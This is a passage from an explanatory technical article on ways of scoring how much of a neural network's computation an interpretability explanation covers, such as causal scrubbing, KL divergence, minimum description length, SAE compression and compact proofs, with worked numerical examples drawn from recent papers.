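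They also replaced all four MLP layers at once, and their method raised the loss less than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. But transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's activations, while their method is trained to preserve the final output. When the researchers trained the methods for the same objectives, theirs was no longer consistently better, although it did better when the test differed from the training objective. A whole-model score therefore depends partly on whether the explanation was trained to preserve the whole model's output.

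### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check whether a substitute works, but they don't necessarily check the researchers' account of why it works. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test the account as well. The researchers first draw their hypothesis as a small diagram of the steps in the computation and specify which part of the model carries out each step. The hypothesis implies that many activations are interchangeable. If a part only represents the answer to a yes-or-no question, you should be able to replace its activation on one input with its activation on any other input that has the same answer. If a part is irrelevant, you should be able to use its activation on any input.

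One of Redwood's examples is a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two attention heads jointly check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind. A third head checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early, and nothing else passes important information directly to the output. Take the sequence `((()`, which fails the first check and passes the second. A simplified version of the test goes like this:

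1. Replace the output of the first two heads with their output on another sequence that fails the first check, such as `()))`.
2. Replace the output of the third head with its output on another sequence that passes the second check, such as `()()`.
3. Replace everything else that feeds directly into the final answer with its value on a random sequence, such as `)(()`.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should still classify the original sequence as unbalanced. The full procedure works backwards from the output and makes the same kind of replacement at every earlier step the hypothesis describes. The researchers repeat it with many random choices and compare the average loss with the original model's. They can also use this average in the formula for loss recovered.

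The two heads in step 1 would pass an ordinary circuit test if they mattered for any reason, even if they were counting something other than what the explanation claims. Causal scrubbing can catch this mistake, because swapping in `()))` would then change information the model uses.

Redwood acknowledges that causal scrubbing, the stricter test, can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis, because it checks only which inputs a part treats as equivalent and not how the part represents the answer. Under the hypothesis that every detail of every activation is relevant, nothing can be replaced and the hypothesis passes automatically, so causal scrubbing too needs a limit on the size of the explanation. The test also compares average losses, so improvements on some inputs can cancel out damage on others.

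Random replacements can also miss a combination that would do serious damage. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for such combinations by adjusting the strengths of the supposedly unneeded pieces to do as much harm as possible. The divergence between the replacement model's next-token probabilities and the original's was 0.83 after 20 rounds of adjustment and 25 after 160. They don't think an explanation has to withstand every such attack, but the result leaves open how hard researchers should search for damaging combinations before accepting a test's score.

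## How often does the explained version behave as the model does?

Behavioural agreement measures how often the replacement model's outputs match the original model's, whether or not the original is right. If the original predicts the wrong word and the replacement predicts the right one, that counts as a disagreement.

### The top token and the whole distribution

The simplest version is the match rate, the share of tokens at which both models give the highest probability to the same next token. A finer version compares all the probabilities. If the original gives token $x$ the probability $P(x)$ and the replacement gives it $Q(x)$, the KL divergence is

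$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The cat slept on the", and compare two explanations:

| | mat | sofa | roof | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | | |
| Explanation 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.416 nats |
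| Explanation 2 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | No | 0.008 nats |

For Explanation 1 the sum is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0 + 0.555 - 0.139 = 0.416$$

Explanation 1 gets the top token right but swaps the probabilities of the other two. Explanation 2 changes the probabilities only slightly, but enough to put "sofa" ahead of "mat". Explanation 1 has the higher match rate, although its KL divergence is about 50 times that of Explanation 2. If the next word in the text were "mat", Explanation 1 would also have the same loss as the original model.

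KL divergence equals the average rise in loss on text sampled from the original model's own probabilities. On human-written text, a replacement can predict better than the original, so loss recovered can exceed 100%. KL divergence can't be negative, so an improvement on the original still counts as a difference. But KL divergence is measured in nats, and turning it into a percentage requires a baseline, with the same problems as before.

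The match rate is already a percentage, but it depends on which tokens researchers include. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a 50% match rate for a replacement model, measured only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out the "boring" ones. If half the tokens in a text were excluded and the replacement matched all of them, a 50% rate on the rest would become 75% overall.

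In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. In a variety of language models, a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, could reconstruct the part of the output distribution that covers the most probable tokens. A circuit with a high match rate could therefore leave out most of the network.

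### A quarter of the prompts

Researchers can also count the prompts they think they can explain satisfactorily. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs. Each graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", a proportion they call difficult to quantify precisely. They developed the method, chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying.

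In one of their successful cases, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

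*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes some failures. When Claude correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed a feature that was active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the method takes the attention patterns as given and this step depended on them. For a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled tokens stood for reconstruction error, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal.

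The quarter is the share of prompts with a satisfying account, not the share of computation explained. Lindsey and colleagues stress that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If each satisfying account covered a tenth of the computation on its prompt, and the other prompts counted as zero, the average across all prompts would be 2.5%. Other judges might also have a different standard for "satisfying". Having a second team rate the same graphs independently would show how much the figure depends on who is judging.

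### Agreement on which inputs?

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a standard test case for circuits. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should answer "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. The rule "answer with the name that appears only once" gives the right answer on every sentence of this form. But if the first clause also mentions Tom, two names appear only once, and the rule no longer gives a single answer.

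Circuits can be narrow in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four common tasks, including IOI, by changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a separate circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. Their score works like loss recovered, except that it uses the gap between the logits of the correct answer and an alternative. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.)

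In just 43 of the 136 pairs of variants compared across three models, each circuit did about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs this worked in one direction only, and in 7 it worked in neither. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the task and model of the 2022 circuit, none of the seven pairs worked in both directions.

The drop can be large. In another task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then has to name the object in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. A researcher who tested only the first kind might think that the circuit explained how the model keeps track of boxes. But in the task of continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs worked in both directions.

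IOI sentences are rare in ordinary text. If a circuit agrees with the model on every possible IOI sentence but makes no predictions for other text, its agreement is 100% on the task but close to 0% over a large sample of text in which every token counts equally.

### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites the example of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Small changes to the settings or the initial weights can lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza". If both networks always answer correctly, an accurate description of the Clock algorithm will match every answer from the Pizza network and still be wrong about how the Pizza network works.

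A replacement can also give the same outputs as the model by a different method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues review evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to show this structure. They contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of inputs. A large enough table gives the same sums as a general method, at least for the numbers it contains.

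*Circuit Tracing* has an extreme example of outputs that match without giving evidence about mechanism. To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which adds the reconstruction errors back in and fixes the attention patterns at their original values. Its outputs match the original model's exactly, but they would match even if the features were useless, because the reconstruction errors would supply whatever was missing. The researchers point out that an exact match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

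A circuit can also agree with a model by combining mechanisms that have little to do with each other. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mix of arithmetic prompts and the box prompts. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as circuits found on each task separately. But the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Only 28% of the connections in the mixed circuit belonged to both of these circuits. One could not tell from the mixed circuit's high scores that it contained two mechanisms.

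### Testing every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Two explanations are incompatible, in their terms, if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

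They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

The first search began with circuits. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork with everything else removed and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

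In an appendix, the researchers describe another XOR network, in which the recorded activations of one neuron fit two interpretations. The neuron's activation is high when neither input is 1, middling when one is, and low when both are. To interpret it as a logic gate, you have to choose a threshold. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is between low and middling, and "neither" if it is between middling and high.

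The second search began with algorithms and tested them by intervening on the network. Suppose an algorithm first computes an intermediate value, such as whether both inputs are 1. The researchers ran the network on one input, copied the activation that supposedly held this value into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied it should. A perfect score required the output to match the algorithm for every pair of inputs. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that scored perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

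The researchers then repeated both searches on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. The circuit counts are underestimates because they tested only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

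It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models, which are trained on far more demanding tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, though only up to four gates. A network that has to do more with the same neurons probably allows fewer alternative explanations. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

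Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. They argue that choosing the sparsest candidate wouldn't solve this, because one extra node is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. For those who do, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a justification for whatever an explanation omits. They also acknowledge that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

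All 85 circuits have 100% agreement, which is a problem for a measure of coverage. They can't each be the whole of the network's computation, and identical scores are no basis for choosing between them.

### How far interventions narrow the candidates

Two explanations with the same outputs often imply different results when an activation is changed, so an experiment can rule one of them out. For example, in the appendix network, 114,230 interpretations passed when the only requirements were that a circuit compute XOR and that its gates fit the neurons' activations. When the researchers instead tested 56 formulas for XOR by intervention, only four passed. The two searches considered different kinds of candidates, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the intervention test was clearly demanding.

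The four surviving formulas are also similar to one another. All of them combine "A and B" with "A or B", or the negations of these. Two of them use the same neurons for the same distinctions and differ only in which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The interventions therefore nearly settled what the first hidden layer computes, but left open which of two neurons holds the value of "A or B".

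In language models, researchers can't list every candidate, but they can test particular claims. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter when Qwen3-0.6B answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the gap between the logits of the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, which zero ablation alone could not have revealed, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

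Interventions often fail to narrow the candidates to one. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one with the intermediate answer Simba and the final answer Scar. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where it did, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the change. Similarly, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two subgraphs of GPT-2 that each solved IOI perfectly but shared only 4.1% of their combined connections.

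Researchers can also use interventions to score a whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the local replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over the following layers. The two models' outputs had matched exactly before the intervention, so agreement under intervention is a much harder test than agreement on ordinary inputs.

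### Should an explanation copy the model's noise?

Perfect agreement would mean reproducing everything about the model's outputs, including patterns that look accidental. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. According to the review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, researchers at Goodfire found features that promote larger numbers, but also one that promotes even numbers when the input is odd, which doesn't seem to help with the task. An explanation in which GPT-2 only picks a later year would be simpler, but its output would sometimes differ from the model's.

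The argument for copying such quirks is that the explanation should describe this model, and the even-number preference is part of what the model computes. People also often study a model because they are worried about its mistakes, and an explanation that omits the causes of those mistakes lacks what they most need to know. On this view, a circuit that performs the task better than the full model fails to match it, just as a worse one does.

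One argument against counting every difference in probability is that many small ones are by-products of a particular training run, irrelevant to how the model does anything. A physicist's account of a pendulum likewise leaves out draughts in the room. Loss recovered partly fits this view, because it ignores how a model divides probability among the tokens that didn't come next. KL divergence is a compromise, because it counts every token but gives little weight to those to which the original model gave low probability. For example, raising one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 and scaling the others down proportionally adds only about 0.0003 nats.

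Language models can give slightly different outputs for the same input, because rounding depends on how the computer groups its calculations, and no explanation should copy this noise. Yavuz repeated some measurements with a different batch size (the number of inputs processed together) and a slightly different way of running the model. The largest change in the gap between two tokens' logits ranged from 0.125 to 0.5, depending on the model. A change of 0.5 turns two equally likely tokens into a 62–38 split. The original model's top token can therefore differ between runs on the same input, so the sensible ceiling for a match rate is how often the model's own runs match, which may be a little below 100%.

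The even-number preference differs from rounding noise because the model applies it consistently. Whether to include it depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe this particular network or how a network can do the task. Describing the preference would add only a sentence to the explanation, but reproducing every probability to three decimal places might take an explanation nearly as large as the model.

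## How many bits does the explanation save?

An explanation that copies more of a model's quirks usually takes longer to state. Description length measures both sides of this trade in bits. Imagine a sender who has to transmit some facts about a model exactly. The sender can list them one by one, or can send an explanation first and then correct its errors. The second method costs

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{corrections})$$

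Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total length, $L_{\text{total}}$. As a coverage measure, the saving is $1 - L_{\text{total}}/L_{\text{list}}$, where $L_{\text{list}}$ is the length of the plain list. A perfect copy of the list needs no corrections but is as long as the list, so it saves nothing. None of the previous three measures lowers a perfect copy's score for its length.

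### Addition modulo 113

Suppose a small network has learned to add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. We can write its behaviour as a table of $113^2 = 12{,}769$ answers. Specifying one of $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so each answer takes $\log_2 113 = 6.82$ bits and the whole table takes 87,087 bits.

Now suppose the network follows the rule except in 128 places. The rule, `(a+b)%113`, has nine characters and takes 72 bits at 8 bits per character. For each exception, the sender has to give its position in the table (13.64 bits) and the network's actual answer (6.82 bits), or 20.46 bits in all. The total is

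$$72 + 128 \times 20.46 = 2{,}691 \text{ bits}$$

which saves 97%. Behavioural agreement for the same rule is 99%, and the two numbers move apart as the exceptions increase:

| Exceptions | Agreement | Total bits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 72 | 99.9% |
| 128 | 99% | 2,691 | 97% |
| 1,277 | 90% | 26,200 | 70% |
| 4,256 | 67% | 87,152 | 0% |
| 6,385 | 50% | 130,713 | −50% |

An exception takes as many bits as three ordinary entries, because the sender has to give two inputs as well as an answer. So with this code, a rule that is right two-thirds of the time saves no bits.

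### The same rule and the network's weights

The 97% saving applies to the table. If the sender has to transmit the network itself, which has 200,000 weights of 32 bits each, the message is 6.4 million bits long and the rule saves about 0% of it. A receiver who knows the rule can't work out the weights, because networks with different weights, and even different algorithms such as Clock and Pizza, can produce the same table. To save more, an explanation would have to state which algorithm the network uses and how each matrix carries it out, and then correct any errors in the weights this predicts.

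The raw table of answers explains nothing, yet it would save 98.6% of the 6.4 million bits in the weights. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the rule's 2,691 bits with the weights and report a saving of 99.96%.

For a language model, by contrast, a table of its behaviour would be far longer than its weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the table would need an entry for each. The weights would therefore save almost 100% of the table's bits even if no one had explained them.

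*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting a limit on the errors and looking for the simplest explanation within it, instead of using a percentage. Researchers can do this because they have complete access to the model. The paper also requires an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it is meant to explain, because calling a component "a mathematical function" is true but uninformative. The rule for addition would fail this test as an account of the network, although it predicts 99% of the outputs.

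### Choosing the size of an SAE

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the activation from a copy of the dictionary. If $k$ features out of $D$ are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

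$$k\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

One SAE for GPT-2 small has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on an average token. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its strength and $\log_2 25{,}000 \approx 14.61$ bits to identify it, so describing the activation takes $65 \times (7 + 14.61) \approx 1{,}405$ bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, so the SAE appears to save 74%.

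That figure leaves out two things. The first is the dictionary, which contains $25{,}000 \times 768$ numbers, or 134 million bits at the same precision. Since the SAE saves 3,971 bits per token, it takes about 34,000 tokens to save as many bits as the dictionary uses. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out because its size is fixed and becomes negligible over a large enough text.

The second is the number of bits needed to correct the SAE's errors, which grows with the text. This SAE explains 93% of the variance, so its errors have 7% of the variance of the activations. If this is true of each of the 768 numbers in an activation, and the errors have a similarly shaped distribution, then sending an error takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07) = 1.9$ fewer bits than sending the original number. This saves 1,473 bits over the whole activation, but the SAE's own code takes 1,405, so the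 net saving is 68 bits out of 5,376, or about 1%. This rough estimate suggests that most of the 74% saving comes from leaving the errors uncorrected.

Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this problem when choosing between SAEs by comparing only those with the same reconstruction error. In a test on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they trained SAEs of various sizes to the same error. They then reduced the precision of the feature strengths as far as they could without noticeably increasing the error, and calculated how many bits each SAE needed.

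The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate size, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Smaller SAEs needed many active features per image, and these looked like fragments or blurs. Larger SAEs needed few active features, but specifying which ones took more bits, and the features looked like whole digits from the training set. Researchers who minimised only the number of active features would have kept choosing larger SAEs.

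To illustrate that extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives $7 + 128 \log_2 50{,}257 = 2{,}006$ bits. The larger figure comes from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them. At 2,006 bits, this dictionary still needs more bits than the ordinary SAE, but far fewer than sending the activations directly. The formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, and you have to count those to see how bad this dictionary is.

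### Splitting up the weights

The same principle can apply to weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write all of a network's weights as a sum of components and look for a sum in which the network needs only a few components to process each input. Each component is a full set of weights, most of which may be zero, so a single component can span several layers.

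To describe what the network does with an input, the sender names the components it uses and states how much each one contributes. With $C$ components in total, this costs

$$\sum_{c \text{ used}} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\right) \text{ bits}$$

Here $r_c$ is the rank of component $c$, the number of rank-one matrices needed to build it. Each rank-one matrix reads from a single direction in the activations and writes to a single direction. The precision $\alpha$ is the number of bits used for each rank-one matrix's contribution.

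The formula determines when two pieces should count as one component. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and $\alpha$ is 10. Two separate pieces take 40 bits on an input that uses both and 20 bits on an input that uses one. Merged, they take 30 bits in either case. Merging therefore saves bits if more than half of the inputs that use at least one piece use both. If $\alpha$ were 30, the threshold would be three-quarters. At $\alpha = 0$ everything merges and the explanation is just the original network, while a very large $\alpha$ keeps every piece separate. Braun and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a setting that controls the resolution of the decomposition.

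Neither the number of components used nor their rank changes smoothly during training, so Braun and colleagues minimised approximations to both. They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One squeezed many inputs through a narrow layer, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such computations over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors. It was less reliable on a network they had built by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, where minor changes to the training settings made a large difference. They describe the result they show for that network as cherry-picked.

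By May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues had extended the approach to the 67-million-parameter language model whose loss scores appeared earlier. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, and the training that finds the pieces uses five penalties. The first two apply when weakening supposedly unneeded pieces changes the output, one when the weakening is random and the other when it is chosen to do as much damage as possible. The third increases with the number of pieces each token needs, the fourth discourages pieces needed on many tokens, and the fifth applies to any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

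The size of the pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition gives a rough idea of the saving, though they don't report one in bits. A piece of an attention matrix consists of 1,536 numbers and a piece of an MLP matrix of 3,840. The 205 pieces used for an average token contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1 to 3% of the 28 million weights in the matrices they decomposed. But the 9,972 pieces in use across all tokens contain 15 to 38 million numbers, which is between about half and four-thirds of the original number of weights. The decomposition therefore gives a short description of what the network does with one token, but may give no saving for the network as a whole.

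### How short can a description of one prediction be?

A description of a single prediction can be too short. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that produced this prediction by themselves and raised its probability to 0.895. But when they adjusted the other pieces to damage the prediction, the probability fell below 0.0005. They also searched for pieces that could withstand this kind of interference and found 150, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same attack.

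The robust description has 150 pieces and the fragile one has six, so the robust one is 25 times as long, although both make the right prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces promote "her" but do not suppress the pathways that would predict other words. They don't consider even the 150-piece description complete.

The robustness requirement is meant to rule out a trick that would otherwise produce very short descriptions. For every training input, one could invent a component that gives the correct output for that input, then add a final component so that they all sum to the original weights. With a billion inputs, naming the right component would take only 30 bits. These components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works, like the SAE dictionary with a feature for every text. Testing them in combination would reveal the trick, because the components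 invented for other inputs would disrupt the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that a short list of the weights used on an input isn't the same as a short description of the computation. Two pieces may be simple separately but interact in a complicated way when their outputs pass through a neuron. They consider it an open problem to find a principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

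### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a related method called surprise accounting, which adds the length of an explanation to the surprise that remains after accepting it. If an explanation gives probability $p$ to something that then happens, the remaining surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits. ARC wants these probabilities to come from reasoning about the network's structure, rather than from running it on many examples.

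Take a hypothetical logic circuit with six inputs that outputs 1 for all 64 input combinations. If you expected each output to be a coin flip, the outputs would carry 64 bits of surprise. Then you notice that the circuit's last step is an OR gate that receives a signal and its negation, so the output is always 1. If this wiring was one of 256 equally likely possibilities, specifying it takes 8 bits. The outputs are no longer surprising, so the total falls from 64 bits to 8, a reduction of 88%. A vaguer explanation that made each output 90% likely to be 1 would leave $64 \times 0.152 = 9.7$ bits of surprise, plus the bits needed to state it.

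Surprise accounting starts from one observation that seems to need explaining, such as a network's high accuracy, and the explanation doesn't have to reproduce every weight or activation. The whole is the initial surprise, so the fraction explained depends heavily on the starting expectation. Someone who already expected each output to be 1 with 90% probability would start with only 9.7 bits of surprise, and the same 8-bit explanation would save them just 18%.

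### The choice of code

All these figures depend on the language of the description, but a standard theorem about description length limits the effect. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the languages. If that program takes 10,000 bits, the saving for the addition table could fall from 97% to 85%, but the saving for something 6.4 million bits long would change by less than 0.2 percentage points.

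However, the theorem concerns the shortest possible descriptions, which no general procedure can find. The codes researchers use can differ by much more. In the addition table with 4,256 exceptions, the rule saved nothing because the sender gave a separate position for each exception. The sender could instead go through the table in order and mark whether the rule gets each entry right, using an efficient code for the marks. The marks would take about 11,700 bits and the corrected answers about 29,000, so the same rule would save 53%.

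A code can also save bits by using relationships between features. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare an SAE that has separate features for birds and for other animals with a code that first records whether there is an animal and, if there is, whether it is a bird. With these frequencies, the first uses 1.62 bits per input on average and the second uses 1.5.

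Numerical precision matters even more. For the GPT-2 SAE, still ignoring the dictionary and the errors, the saving depends on how many bits each number gets:

| Bits per number | With the SAE | Activation sent directly | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,145 | 2,304 | 50% |
| 7 | 1,405 | 5,376 | 74% |
| 15 | 1,925 | 11,520 | 83% |
| 31 | 2,965 | 23,808 | 88% |

The saving increases with precision because the direct method sends 768 numbers and the SAE sends only 65. At high precision, most of the saved bits encode digits that may not affect the model's behaviour.

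Researchers can answer this objection by choosing the precision based on the permitted error, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did for MNIST. They found that using about 5 bits per number changed the error by only about 0.0001, out of a permitted total of 0.0150. This removes one arbitrary choice, but researchers still have to decide how much error to permit.

### Facts that don't compress

A network may also store facts that follow no rule, such as a random seven-digit number for each of 1,000 names. Someone who finds all the numbers and shows how the network looks them up has explained this behaviour completely. But because the numbers are random, no description is shorter than listing them, so the explanation saves no bits.

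One reply is to measure the saving against the weights. Braun and colleagues expect that a network could store a fact such as "the sky is blue" in a single component, perhaps spread over several layers. The fact might take a few dozen bits to state, while the weights that store it take thousands. But as with the addition rule, no one can reconstruct those weights from knowing the fact.

Another reply is to divide the saving by the largest saving any explanation could achieve. For the random numbers, that largest saving is zero, so the fraction would be undefined, which is at least better than calling the behaviour 0% explained. In the addition table with 128 exceptions, marking each entry as right or wrong cuts the total from 2,691 bits to about 1,980, and if the exceptions are random, no description can be much shorter. The largest possible saving is then about 98%, so the original 97% is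 nearly all of it. For a language model, though, nobody knows the length of the shortest description, so nobody can calculate this fraction.

### Short descriptions that nobody understands

The shortest explanation of a network could be as hard to read as a compressed file. Gauderis and colleagues therefore split the length of an explanation into two parts. The first part specifies the model's components and how they connect, and a computer can minimise its length. The second relates those components to ideas that a particular person already has. If a new decomposition shortens the first part by 1,000 bits but lengthens the second by 1,500, it is a worse explanation than the old one.

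They argue that shorter descriptions are often easier for people to understand, because the regularities a model exploits to do a task are often the ones people use to understand it. They call this a conjecture, and none of their formal results depend on it. They also suggest designing the code to give shorter descriptions to structures that people tend to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks models by length in the same order that people would rank them by difficulty, a shorter description is guaranteed to be a better explanation. But designing such a code requires knowing what people find difficult.

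The Goodfire decomposition provides some evidence for the conjecture. In one test, a language model saw several examples that activated a piece and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. After the researchers filtered out low-importance uses, the model did about as well on the pieces as on the features of ordinary transcoders. One piece in the pathway from "princess" to "her" was active on female names, but also in apparently unrelated contexts, possibly scientific ones.

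Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Anyone can apply `(a+b)%113` in a moment, but an equally short program that ran for years before producing the same table would get the same score. Compact proofs avoid this problem because their measure of an explanation includes the work of checking it.

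## How short a proof about the model does the explanation allow?

Suppose a network gives the right answer on 99.92% of all possible inputs. You can prove this without understanding the network by running it on every input. The proof is exact, but checking it takes as much work as all those runs, and each extra token of input multiplies the work by the size of the vocabulary. Understanding the network may allow a shorter proof. For example, if the order of the tokens never affects the answer, one run can cover every ordering of the same tokens.

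In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use such shortcuts to score explanations. They turn an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a number, and they prove that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The explanation gets two scores. The first is the amount of compute needed to run the program, which is roughly the length of the proof. The second is the tightness of the bound, or how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy. Neither score includes the time researchers spend finding the explanation.

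A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Using a perfect copy of the network as the explanation doesn't shorten the proof, because proving anything with it requires running every input. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the proof has to assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that uses the most harmful possible values instead of zeros or averages.

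The method also has a natural zero point, which Gross describes in an interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. If a network is always right, the accuracy guaranteed by running it on some of the inputs rises in a straight line with the computation used, from 0% with no inputs to 50% with half of them. An explanation contributes something only if its proof does better than this line.

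### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, which differed only in their random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The network works by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A number's position hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention.

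The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. Here are six of them, with costs in arithmetic operations and rounded to powers of two:

| Proof | Cost | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
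| Sub-cubic, attention scores approximated | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with a cheaper check of the approximation | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

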